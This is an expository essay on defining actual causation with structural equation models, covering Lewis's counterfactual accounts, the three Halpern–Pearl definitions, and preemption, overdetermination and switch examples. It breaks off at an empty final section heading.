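# Defining actual causation from general principles

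## What actual causation is and how causal models describe it

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one brought about the other. Suppose a patient takes an aspirin on Tuesday evening and the headache goes away. If the aspirin made it go away, then taking the aspirin was an actual cause of the relief. "Aspirin cures headaches" is a claim about aspirin and headaches in general. It can be true while the claim about Tuesday is false, for instance because the patient vomited up the tablet and the headache wore off by itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the stock example of a general claim is "smoking causes cancer". Philosophers often call the particular relation "token" or "singular" causation and the general one "type-level" causation.

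Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, describes how philosophers who followed David Lewis had long worked mainly on causation between particular events, while econometricians, epidemiologists and computer scientists developed mathematical models for general causal claims. Around 2000, Hitchcock, a philosopher, and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl began using those models to define causation between particular events as well.

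Courts need to identify actual causes. A judge deciding who must pay for a burnt house already knows that fires burn houses, and wants to know which fire burned this one. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2001), describe two fires advancing on a house, where fire A destroys it before fire B arrives. Many juries, they write, would call fire A the actual cause, even though fire B would certainly have burned the house down if fire A had not. Under the "but for" test, which Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Fire A fails this test because fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. Anyone explaining a single outcome faces similar questions, such as a historian tracing a war back through particular events.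 Halpern and Pearl also had automated diagnosis in mind, since a program that explains a fault has to find what caused it on that occasion.

### Models, contexts and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that connect them. Exogenous variables represent background conditions, and their values are given. The rest are endogenous variables, which the model accounts for. Each has exactly one structural equation, which gives its value in terms of the other variables.

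The running example comes from Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, the paper in which the philosopher Sander Beckers and the computer scientist Joost Vennekens set out to derive a definition from stated principles. A girl named Suzy and a boy named Billy sometimes throw rocks at a bottle. ST is 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, BT does the same for Billy, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. Either rock is enough to break the bottle and neither child misses, so the model needs a single substantive equation:

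BS = ST or BT

The model does not explain why the children throw. Background conditions determine that, and authors conventionally omit equations that only copy a value from the background. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Here a context determines who throws, so there are four contexts, and the bottle survives in only one. A model M and a context u together form a causal setting, (M, u). The models in this literature are almost always acyclic, meaning that no variable depends on itself through any series of equations. The equations can then be solved in order, and each context gives every variable exactly one value.

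Unlike an ordinary equation, a structural equation has a direction, so changing ST can change BS but not the other way around. This direction makes it possible to compute what would have happened. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged.

In the context where only Suzy throws, ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1. Setting ST to 0 leaves BT at 0, so BS becomes 0 or 0, which is 0. The bottle would therefore not have shattered without Suzy's throw. Setting BS to 0 instead leaves ST at 1, because the equation for ST has not changed. This describes a world in which Suzy threw but something kept the bottle whole. Someone who merely found an unbroken bottle could infer that nobody had thrown, but setting a variable by intervention doesn't support inferences about its causes. This is why interventions suit questions about what a change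 would have brought about.

Defining causation with equations that already describe causal influence seems circular. Halpern and Pearl reply that they are not trying to reduce causation to something non-causal. The equations express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and the task is to use them, along with everything known about a particular fire, to determine what caused it. Whether this is satisfying depends on what one wants from a definition. In the example of the two fires, assuming the equations still leaves the hard question open, because everybody agrees about what fires do to houses but not about which fire destroyed this one.

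### Counterfactual dependence

The "but for" test now has an exact form. Write [C ← c′] in front of a statement to mean that the statement holds after the intervention that sets C to c′. In the formulation of Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, an effect E = e counterfactually depends on C = c in a causal setting (M, u) when two conditions hold:

- C = c and E = e are both true in (M, u);
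- there is some other value c′ of C such that [C ← c′] E ≠ e is true in (M, u).

With only Suzy throwing, BS = 1 depends on ST = 1, as calculated above. It does not depend on BT = 0, because the bottle would still have broken if Billy had thrown as well. Both results match intuition. Beckers and Vennekens think this simple kind of dependence covers most everyday causal judgements, and it fits Lewis's idea that a cause makes a difference.

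Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, uses the name "simple theory" for the view that actual causation is counterfactual dependence. The theory makes two claims. The first is that dependence is sufficient for causation. Most authors who work with causal models accept this, though some philosophers are reluctant to count omissions as causes and would not say that a gardener's failure to water the plants caused their death. The second is that dependence is necessary for causation, and three kinds of example count against it. In a fourth, about a railway switch, there is also no dependence, but most people agree with the theory that there is no causation.

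### Four stories in which dependence fails

In a case of symmetric overdetermination, Suzy and Billy both throw, and their rocks strike the bottle at the same instant. The equation is still BS = ST or BT, and in this context ST = 1 and BT = 1, so BS = 1. If ST is set to 0, BS is still 1 because BT = 1, and if BT is set to 0, BS is still 1 because ST = 1. The shattering therefore depends on neither throw alone. It does depend on the pair, since setting both to 0 gives BS = 0, so on the simple theory the two throws together could count as a cause even though neither does individually.

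Beckers and Vennekens report that most people judge each throw to be a cause. This is the least settled of the four verdicts. Lewis said he had no clear intuitions about such cases and refused to test theories against them, and Hitchcock's 2001 account counts neither throw as a cause.

**Early preemption.** In a story of Hitchcock's, an assassin in training is on a first mission. Trainee is an excellent shot. Supervisor stands by and will shoot Victim if Trainee loses nerve. Trainee fires, and Victim dies. With each variable equal to 1 if the person named shoots or, for Victim, dies, the equations are:

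Victim = Trainee or Supervisor  
Supervisor = not Trainee

The context sets Trainee to 1, so Supervisor is 0 and Victim is 1. If Trainee is instead set to 0, Supervisor becomes 1, and Victim, which is Trainee OR Supervisor, is still 1. Victim dies either way, so the death does not depend on Trainee's shot. But hardly anyone doubts that the shot killed Victim, and no one else fired.

The simple theory correctly counts Supervisor's shot as a cause in the context where Trainee loses nerve and Supervisor fires, because setting Supervisor to 0 while Trainee stays at 0 gives Victim = 0. But when Trainee kills the victim unaided, the theory implies that Trainee's shot is not a cause, merely because Supervisor was ready to fire.

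In **late preemption**, the backup process stops only because the effect has already happened. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and a moment later Billy's passes through the space where it had been. In the assassin story, by contrast, the backup process stops before the effect happens. The example of the two fires is also a case of late preemption.

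With BS = ST or BT, the context again sets both ST and BT to 1. Setting ST to 0 leaves BS at 1, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Setting BT to 0 also leaves BS at 1. Yet people agree that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. The field has regularly used this example for a quarter of a century. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls preemption cases the literature's "bread and butter", and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still uses the two rocks as the canonical illustration.

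This calculation is the same as the one for symmetric overdetermination, because both stories have the same three variables, equation and context. Any definition that takes only a model and a context as input must therefore give the same answer about Billy's throw in both. If it counts his throw as a cause, it is wrong about late preemption by common judgement, and if it does not, it is wrong about overdetermination. It also cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's within the late preemption story, since swapping ST and BT changes neither the equation nor the context. No such definition can solve this, because the model does not include the information that Suzy's rock arrived first.

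So the description needs more detail. One could give BS a third value, with 1 for "shatters from Suzy's rock" and 2 for "shatters from Billy's rock". Halpern and Pearl say that this "borders on cheating", since whoever assigns the value must already know which throw was the cause. They prefer to add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, whereas Beckers and Vennekens add information about when events occur. The simple theory still fails with either addition, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown.

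**The switch.** An engineer stands by a switch in the railway line as a train approaches. She flips it, and the train takes the left-hand track instead of the right. Further on the tracks rejoin, and the train reaches its destination. The equations, with LT and RT for the left and right tracks, are:

Dest = LT or RT  
LT = Switch  
RT = not Switch

The engineer flips the switch, so Switch = 1, LT = 1, RT = 0 and Dest = 1. If Switch were 0, LT would be 0 and RT would be 1, but Dest would still be 1. The arrival again does not depend on the flip, but this time most people accept the result, because they think the flip changed the route and did not cause the arrival. This judgment is also disputed, since Halpern and Pearl are willing to call the flip a cause if one takes seriously the possibility that a track might be out of order.

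The switch example is awkward because it has the same structure as the assassin example. Since LT = Switch only passes a value along, Switch can replace LT in the equation for Dest, which gives Dest = Switch or RT, with RT = not Switch. Renaming Switch to Trainee, RT to Supervisor and Dest to Victim gives exactly the equations for early preemption, with the same values throughout. Yet the common verdict is that the trainee is a cause and the switch is not. An example due to McDermott has the same structure, and the verdict on it is closer to the one on the switch. Someone catches a cricket ball that would otherwise have hit a solid brick wall, and beyond the wall is a window. Few people would say that the catch saved the window. Unlike in the bottle stories, the model does not obviously leave out anything that happened. Anyone who wants to keep both verdicts has to find a difference between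 a supervisor with a gun and a second railway track that bears on causation, or else conclude that one of the verdicts is a mistake.

Six candidate causes appear in the four stories, and the test of dependence treats all of them alike.

| Story | Candidate cause | Effect as things were | Effect without the candidate | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric overdetermination | Suzy's throw | 1 | 1 | cause |
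| Symmetric overdetermination | Billy's throw | 1 | 1 | cause |
| Early preemption | Trainee's shot | 1 | 1 | cause |
| Late preemption | Suzy's throw | 1 | 1 | cause |
| Late preemption | Billy's throw | 1 | 1 | not a cause |
| Switch | flipping the switch | 1 | 1 | not a cause |

One can keep the simple theory and reject the verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Northcott argued in 2021 that preemption does not undermine the identification of causation with dependence, but few have taken this view. The usual response is to look for a relation close to dependence that gives the right answers. In the preemption stories, the effect would depend on the cause if there were no backup, so a natural first idea is to ignore the backup and apply the test again.

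Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, points out that this idea raises two questions. The technical question is what it means, in terms of the equations, to ignore a backup. The other is why anyone should care whether the effect would depend on the cause in a situation that leaves out part of what was there. Beckers complains that nearly all the work on actual causation has gone into the technical question. But there are many ways to ignore a backup, and they give different definitions. This leaves open what has to be added to dependence, or put in its place, and what would justify choosing one definition over another.

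## Counterfactual definitions and how counterexamples reshaped them

In 1973, David Lewis responded by defining causation through chains of counterfactual dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his theory, a causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which counterfactually depends on the one before it, and an event c causes an event e when such a chain leads from c to e. So c can cause e even if e does not counterfactually depend on c.

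Lewis defined counterfactuals using possible worlds, without structural equations. Roughly, he counted "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" as true when some possible world without c and e is more similar to the actual world than any world without c in which e still occurs. He also ruled out "backtracking" from an absent effect to an absent cause, as interventions do. Structural equations can therefore replace his possible worlds in what follows.

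### Lewis's three accounts

Early preemption was the case that made Lewis add the chains. A standard example has two assassins, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger, which is the story of Trainee and Supervisor again. To find a chain there, the model needs a variable for something that happens between the shot and the death, such as the bullet being in the air:

Bullet = Trainee  
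Supervisor = not Trainee  
Victim = Bullet or Supervisor

The trainee fires, so Bullet is 1, Supervisor is 0 and Victim is 1. Bullet depends on Trainee. Victim depends on Bullet, because setting Bullet to 0 leaves Trainee at 1, so Supervisor stays at 0 and nobody kills the victim. This chain of dependence from the shot to the death makes the shot a cause.

The drawback of chains is that they make causation transitive, meaning that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. The assassins and the railway switch have the same equations, with Bullet in place of the left-hand track, so on this theory flipping the switch causes the train's arrival. Ned Hall gives an even odder example, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to keep walking, so the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking.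 Lewis accepted this. He thought it sounds wrong only because people confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this boulder did.

Chains of dependence fail in cases of **late preemption**. The presence of Suzy's rock in mid-flight depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on the rock being there, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. Every other event between the throw and the shattering fails to link them for the same reason.

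The actual shattering would depend on Suzy's throw if the one Billy would have produced a moment later counted as a different shattering. Lewis rejected this solution because, if a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the same rule would make the victim's dinner a cause of death.

In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed quasi-dependence instead. If Suzy makes the same throw with Billy absent, the shattering depends on her throw in the ordinary way, and the process from her hand to the bottle is intrinsically the same as in the original case. Lewis said that the original shattering therefore quasi-depends on her throw, and he allowed causal chains to contain steps of either dependence or quasi-dependence.

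Jonathan Schaffer's **trumping** cases are counterexamples to the quasi-dependence definition. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer, so they advance because of the major. But nothing interrupts the sergeant's order. It reaches the soldiers exactly as it would have if the major had been silent, and in that case the advance would have depended on it. The advance therefore quasi-depends on the sergeant's order, so the definition wrongly counts that order as a cause.

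Lewis's last theory, published in 2000, replaces dependence with influence. An alteration of an event is a version of it that differs slightly in time or manner. One event influences another when a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the first would have brought about a range of different alterations of the second. One event causes another when a chain of influence connects them. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown sooner, the bottle would have broken differently, but small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference.

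However, a large enough change to Billy's throw does make a difference, because his rock would have broken the bottle if he had thrown it well before Suzy threw hers. Lewis has to say that this change is too distant from the actual throw to count, but he gives no measure of distance to justify that. His account of causation as influence also counts too many things as causes. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced the fire, but few people would say that it caused the fire rather than the delay.

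Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that influence also leaves out genuine causes. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, and Sylvie, who never misses, aims so that her ball will ricochet twice on the way. The balls collide and happen to exchange trajectories exactly. Sylvie's ball follows Bruno's line and breaks the jar, while Bruno's ricochets into empty air. If Sylvie had fired a millisecond later or aimed a degree to the left, the balls would have missed each other, and Bruno's would have broken the jar at the same moment and in the same way. So her shot seems to have no influence on the shattering, although her ball broke the jar.

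Sungho Choi replied in 2005 that a chain of influence does exist. If the mass or shape of Sylvie's ball just before the collision is altered, instead of its position, the balls still collide, but differently, and the jar breaks differently. Her shot therefore influences the state of the ball, which influences the shattering. The reply gets the verdict right, but it depends on treating a heavier or misshapen ball as a near alteration, and Lewis gave no measure of nearness.

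### The Halpern–Pearl conditions

Instead of using chains, Halpern and Pearl ask whether the effect would depend on the cause in somewhat different circumstances, which they call a structural contingency. In the example of the two fires, the house's burning does not depend on fire A in the actual circumstances, but it does under the contingency that nobody started fire B. It equally depends on fire B under the contingency that nobody started fire A, so a definition that allowed every contingency would make both fires causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore want to admit only contingencies that do not interfere with the process that actually brought about the effect. This restriction is difficult to state exactly, and Halpern, with Pearl and alone, has done so in three different ways.

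All three versions share a frame. Let X be one or more endogenous variables with actual values x, and let φ be the effect, which can be any statement about the values of endogenous variables. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in the causal setting (M, u) when three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- **AC2.** φ depends on X = x under a permitted contingency. The versions differ over which contingencies they permit.
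- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC3 excludes unnecessary events from the cause. Without it, dropping a lit match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

In the **original** version, of 2001, AC2 has two parts. One must be able to divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find other values x′ for X and some values w for W, such that:

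- (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] φ is false;
- (b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ is true for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.

Z is meant to contain the variables in the process that runs from cause to effect, and W all the others. Part (a) applies the "but for" test with W set to the values w, which need not be its actual values. Part (b) limits the choice of w by requiring that, with the cause in place, the effect still occurs when W is set to w, even if any of the variables in Z are returned to their actual values.

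The rocks show why (b) is there. Halpern and Pearl's model has five variables, where SH means that Suzy's rock hits the bottle and BH that Billy's rock hits the intact bottle:

BS = SH or BH  
SH = ST  
BH = BT and not SH

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. With BT in W and set to 0, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and survives if she does not. Condition (b) also holds, so her throw is a cause.

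By the same test, Billy's throw is not a cause. It can affect the bottle only through BH, so BH must be in Z, because fixing BH would block that effect. Part (a) requires the bottle to survive without his throw, so the contingency must make SH equal to 0. Part (b) then allows BH to be reset to its actual value, 0. With SH and BH both 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so (b) fails for every choice of W.

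Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which (b) is too weak. A prisoner can be killed in two ways. B can shoot him with a gun that A has loaded, or C can load a gun and fire it without anyone's help:

D = (A and B) or C

In the actual situation, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. Nobody would say that A's loading the gun killed the prisoner. But if we put B and C in W and set B to 1 and C to 0, the prisoner dies if A loads and lives if A does not. No variables between A and D need to be restored, so (b) holds too, and the original definition counts loading the gun as a cause of death.

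The **updated** version, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, keeps (a) and strengthens (b). The effect must now occur for every subset of W that one sets to its values in w while leaving the rest of W alone. In the prisoner's case, one may set C to 0 and leave B at its actual value of 0. The prisoner then survives even though A loaded the gun, so (b) fails and A = 1 is no longer a cause.

Under the original definition, AC3 limits every cause to the value of a single variable, as Eiter and Lukasiewicz and, separately, Hopkins proved. The 2005 paper took this to be true of the updated definition too, but Halpern showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the updated definition allows some causes to involve more than one variable.

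In a later counterexample by Christopher Hitchcock, based on one by Eric Hiddleston, Assassin has a change of heart and does not poison Victim's coffee. Bodyguard, not knowing this, puts in an antidote, and Victim survives. The updated definition counts the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival, because survival would depend on it if Assassin had poisoned the coffee. Jonathan Livengood's counterexample is an election in which candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2. The definition does not count the votes for B as causes of A's victory, but it does if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8, and A would only have tied if one of B's voters had also switched to C. Under that contingency, A's victory depends on a vote for B.

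Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that one can usually deal with such cases by adding variables, or by adding a theory of what is normal, and finds these remedies "not always so satisfactory". The **modified** version changes AC2 itself. It requires a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w*, and other values x′ for X, such that:

[X ← x′, W ← w*] φ is false.

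The definition now allows variables to be held only at their actual values. Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, so part (b) follows from AC1 and is no longer needed. Assassin did not poison the coffee, so one may no longer suppose that he did, and the antidote is not a cause. Eight of A's voters did not switch to C, so the votes for B are not causes either.

Hitchcock had already used this restriction in 2001. Halpern and Pearl considered it that year but rejected it because they thought some genuine causes show up only when variables are set to values they did not actually have. Their example was a forest fire started by two arsonists at once. The modified definition is simpler, but it has trouble with such cases of symmetric overdetermination.

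### The modified definition on the two rocks

In late preemption the definition works smoothly. Each row below gives the values of the five variables after one intervention.

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

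If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle breaks anyway. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so the definition allows BH to be held at 0, and then the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore satisfies AC2 and is a cause. Billy's throw does not satisfy AC2, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does, and holding more variables at their actual values only keeps the bottle broken. Halpern thinks this matches how people argue about the case, since they point out that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

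In symmetric overdetermination the model is BS = ST or BT, with both throws equal to 1. If Suzy does not throw, only Billy's throw can be held fixed, at its actual value of 1, and the bottle still breaks. So her throw is not a cause, and neither is his. Setting both throws to 0 keeps the bottle from breaking, but setting only one to 0 does not, so the pair satisfies AC3 and is the cause. Halpern calls each throw *part of a cause*.

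Beckers and Vennekens count this as a new counterexample, since most people call each throw a cause. In defence of the modified definition, Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. He proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so counting parts as causes adds nothing that the earlier definitions would reject. He also sees an advantage in the modified definition, because it distinguishes two situations that the earlier ones treat alike. When two fires or two rocks are both needed, each is a cause by itself, but when either would be enough, each is only part of a cause.

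His third argument is that the verdict changes when the model describes how the effect came about. Halpern uses a forest fire with lightning and a dropped match, but the rocks serve as well. Add three variables, for being hit by Suzy's rock only, by Billy's only, and by both:

OnlyS = ST and not BT  
OnlyB = BT and not ST  
Both = ST and BT  
BS = OnlyS or OnlyB or Both

If we hold OnlyB at its actual value, 0, and remove Suzy's throw, then Both and OnlyS are 0 and the bottle survives, so her throw is a full cause. By the same reasoning, so is Billy's. Halpern considers this result desirable because someone who puts the mechanism into the model evidently cares about it, and without Suzy the bottle would have broken by a different mechanism.

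The argument proves a little too much. If one adds only OnlyB and writes BS = ST or OnlyB, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not even part of one. Halpern accepts this too, because he thinks that anyone using such a model is interested only in whether Suzy's throw was responsible. But these are the equations for late preemption, with OnlyB in place of BH. Leaving out a variable therefore gives the same verdict as if Suzy's rock had hit first, although the rocks still land together.

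The antidote case raises a difficulty for the appeal to parts of causes. Victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and both conditions hold, so the case has the same structure as the two simultaneous rocks. Bodyguard's antidote is therefore part of a cause of Victim's survival, just as Suzy's throw is part of a cause of the shattering. If people ordinarily count parts of causes as causes, the definition gets the rocks right but the antidote wrong, and if they do not, it gets the antidote right but the rocks wrong. Halpern replies that calling the antidote part of a cause is not so unreasonable, and that considering what is normal can separate the cases for those who disagree.

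A contributing cause in law also may not be part of a cause under this definition. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms is enough to kill them, the two companies together are the cause. If it takes 80, A alone is the cause and B is not part of it, because A's share was enough on its own and B's was not. Halpern notes that the law would typically call B a contributing cause, and he proposes handling such cases with a separate measure of blame.

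### Objections to contingencies

Beckers and Vennekens object to the whole method of testing dependence under contingencies, because no principle lies behind the rules for which contingencies count. The rules are technical, and they allow many situations that there seems to be no reason to consider. Beckers and Vennekens accept Halpern and Pearl's rationale for the railway switch, that a track might be out of order. But the rationale does not carry over to late preemption, where the contingency is that Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and his rock fails to hit. In the story, Billy's throw was accurate and would have broken the bottle, so appealing to the possibility that he might miss contradicts the story.

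Beckers and Vennekens ask why one should keep any of the actual facts if contingencies represent what is possible in general, regardless of what happened on this occasion. One could just as well imagine that Suzy missed and conclude that Billy's throw was the cause.

The modified definition meets part of this complaint, because it has a simple rule motivated by staying with what actually happened. The difficulty about Billy's rock remains, though, because holding variables at their actual values can still produce a situation that did not happen. BH = 0 is an actual fact, but combining it with BT = 1 and SH = 0 describes something that never occurred and that violates the equation for BH.

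Beckers and Vennekens also object to the model. An equation is supposed to describe a mechanism, and the mechanism that carries Billy's rock to the bottle has nothing to do with Suzy's rock, so SH does not belong in the equation for BH. If SH is included and only Billy throws, then Suzy's *not* throwing helps to bring about the shattering, since it makes SH equal to 0 and BH can be 1 only if SH is 0. They find this very counterintuitive. They think SH is in the equation only to record that a bottle can't break twice, which is a fact about time, and that one should record the order of events separately.

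The equation can fairly be defended, because Halpern and Pearl define BH as Billy's rock hitting the *intact* bottle, and whether the bottle is intact depends on Suzy's rock. Halpern adds that the model need not fix who hits first, since the context can settle that, and Beckers and Vennekens agree that this removes the worry about building Suzy's lead into the equations. He also mentions models with a separate variable for the state of the bottle at each moment, and reports that they do not essentially change the analysis. In such a model, Billy's hit could depend on whether the bottle was still standing, with no mention of Suzy. When Billy throws alone, none of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions makes Suzy's absence a cause of the shattering. It counts as a contributor only by Beckers and Vennekens's own standard. Defending the equation this way means accepting that the verdict depends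 on timing, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about where to represent the timing.

Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that accounts which test dependence under contingencies solve overdetermination and preemption with a strategy that gives the wrong results for switches. Under the modified definition, Trainee's shot is a cause in early preemption because the victim lives if one holds Supervisor at 0 and removes the shot. The same reasoning makes flipping the switch a cause in the model with two tracks, because the train never arrives if one holds the right-hand track at 0 and removes the flip. Flipping is not a cause in a model with a single variable for which track the train takes. To get this common verdict from the model with two tracks, Halpern has to add that a train which fails to take the track it was sent down is abnormal.

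None of this has displaced the Halpern–Pearl definitions. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* calls them by far the most influential accounts of causation. Beckers nevertheless objects there that part (b) of the first two versions makes no sense as a condition of sufficiency, since it does not require the supposedly sufficient facts to have occurred. The third, modified version escapes that criticism, and Beckers proves it equivalent to a definition built from necessity and sufficiency. In computing, *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) discusses only the modified version in detail, because it builds on the limitations of the other two.

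It is also easier to compute. To confirm that one variable's value is a cause, a program has to find a set of variables to hold fixed and an alternative value to try, and can then check the answer by solving the equations once. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. Under the original definition the same question is one complexity level harder, because checking a proposed answer also means going through the subsets of Z. However, Halpern knows of "no way to argue convincingly" that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

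## Arguments for and against reasoning from examples

Work on actual causation goes through cycles of conjecture, counterexample and repair. Lewis, Halpern and Pearl all revised their definitions after someone found a case that the definitions got wrong. In 2010 the philosopher Clark Glymour and eight co-authors traced this method to Plato's *Meno*. There Socrates asks what virtue is, and Meno proposes that it is the ability to govern people. Socrates asks whether that can be right for a child or a slave, who govern nobody, and Meno has to try again.

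Glymour and his co-authors doubt that reasoning from examples will lead to a correct definition, though they do not rule one out. Their main reason is that philosophers have tried their definitions on a dozen or so cases, and the number of possible cases is enormous.

### Counting the possible cases

Take one effect and three candidate causes, each with two possible values. To write the effect's equation, one has to choose which of the causes appear in it and then say what value the effect takes for every combination of their values. One cause has two values, so there are 2² = 4 possible equations. Two causes have four combinations of values, which gives 2⁴ = 16 equations, and three causes have eight, which gives 2⁸ = 256. There are three ways to pick a single cause and three ways to pick a pair. If the case where the effect depends on none of them counts as one more structure, the total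 is

1 + (3 × 4) + (3 × 16) + 256 = 317.

The causes may also influence one another, as Trainee's shot influences Supervisor's. The table below gives the number of ways three causes can do this without forming a loop. An arrow from one cause to another means the first appears in the equation for the second.

| Arrows among the three causes | Ways to place them | Equations for each placement | Total | Total if every arrow matters |
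|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one | 6 | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| two, in a chain | 6 | 4 × 4 | 96 | 24 |
| two, from one cause to both others | 3 | 4 × 4 | 48 | 12 |
| two, from two causes to the third | 3 | 16 | 48 | 30 |
| three | 6 | 4 × 16 | 384 | 120 |
| all | 25 | | 601 | 199 |

Any of the 317 structures for the effect can go with any of the 601 for the causes, so there are 317 × 601 = 190,517 models.

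Some of these models are redundant, because their equations include a cause that makes no difference to the result. If every cause in an equation must make a difference for at least one setting of the others, only 2 of the 4 equations with one cause remain, 10 of the 16 with two, and 218 of the 256 with three. The effect then has 1 + 6 + 30 + 218 = 255 possible structures and the causes have 199, which leaves 255 × 199 = 50,745 models. With five causes that do not influence one another, the effect alone has 2³² possible equations, more than 4 billion.

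These totals overstate the problem a little, because many of the models differ only in their labels. A definition that uses only equations and values gives the same verdicts whichever cause is called A, and whether an event's happening is written as 1 or 0. So let 1 stand for whatever value each variable actually has. With three independent causes, the equation must then give 1 when all three causes are 1, but it can give either value for the other seven combinations, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 equations. Counting equations as the same when they differ only in which cause is which reduces these to 40, and a dozen well-chosen examples could cover a fair part of them. The same reduction for five causes still leaves 18,666,624 equations, and it isn't available to someone who thinks that throwing a rock and not throwing one should count differently.

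The argument also weakens the use of examples to support a definition more than their use to refute one. One clear counterexample refutes a definition however many cases remain unexamined, so the prisoner whose gun A loaded is still a problem for the original Halpern–Pearl definition. But when people trust a definition because it has survived the dozen standard examples, the number of unexamined cases undermines that trust.

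One could still hope that larger cases contain nothing new. Glymour and his co-authors deny this, since they find that cases with four or five causes raise puzzles of their own. Halpern's polluted river can be extended to make one. Suppose that 80 kilograms of pollutant kill the fish, and that company A dumps 100, B dumps 60 and C dumps 10. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition A alone is the cause, as before, and B and C are not even parts of one. Now add company D, which dumps another 10:

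- without A, the others dump 60 + 10 + 10 = 80, and the fish die;
- without A and B they dump 20, and the fish live;
- without A and C, or without A and D, they dump 70, and the fish live.

The causes are now the pairs A and B, A and C, and A and D. Because D dumped ten kilograms, B and C are now parts of causes, and A, which dumped enough to kill every fish by itself, is now part of a cause instead of the cause. Did C help to kill the fish, and does the answer depend on whether D dumped ten kilograms or nine? The example of the two rocks does not help to answer this, and it is hard to find anyone with a firm intuition about it.

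### Diagrams, starting states and authority

They also object to the drawings that philosophers use. In a "neuron diagram", circles stand for neurons that fire or stay silent, and arrows stand for signals between them. Two arrows into one circle show that two neurons affect a third, but not how, and ten different equations fit the drawing. For example, the third neuron might fire if either of the others does, or only if both do. The graphs that accompany causal models are ambiguous in the same way when an author omits the equations.

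Authors add conventions to neuron diagrams to show what the basic notation leaves out, and these conventions change from one figure to the next. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul draw a thick shaded arrow for a neuron that acts on a distant one with nothing in between, and a few pages later they use a thicker arrow for a stronger signal. They explain the convention each time, so a careful reader will not be misled. Writing out the equations, as Halpern and Pearl do, avoids the problem.

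The neglect of a system's starting state is harder to avoid. Suppose that either of two switches is enough to light a lamp, so that Lamp = S1 or S2, and that both are on. If somebody turned both on at the same instant, this is symmetric overdetermination, and many people would call each flip a cause. But if S1 had been on since the morning and somebody turned on S2 at noon, S2 did not cause the lamp to light, because it was already lit. The equation and the final values are the same in both stories, but the starting states differ. Glymour and his co-authors say that most accounts ignore such changes through time. Adding a variable for each moment, or information about timing, would distinguish the two stories, but somebody has to notice that the addition is needed.

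If a definition is meant to tell people how they *ought* to judge, the verdicts that support it need some authority, and Glymour and his co-authors see no reason to think that philosophers' judgements about assassins and rocks have any. If it is meant to describe how people *do* judge, psychologists should test it, and in 2010 Glymour and his co-authors found very little research that did. Agreement with a few philosophers' verdicts therefore doesn't show that a definition succeeds at either task.

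### What examples can still do

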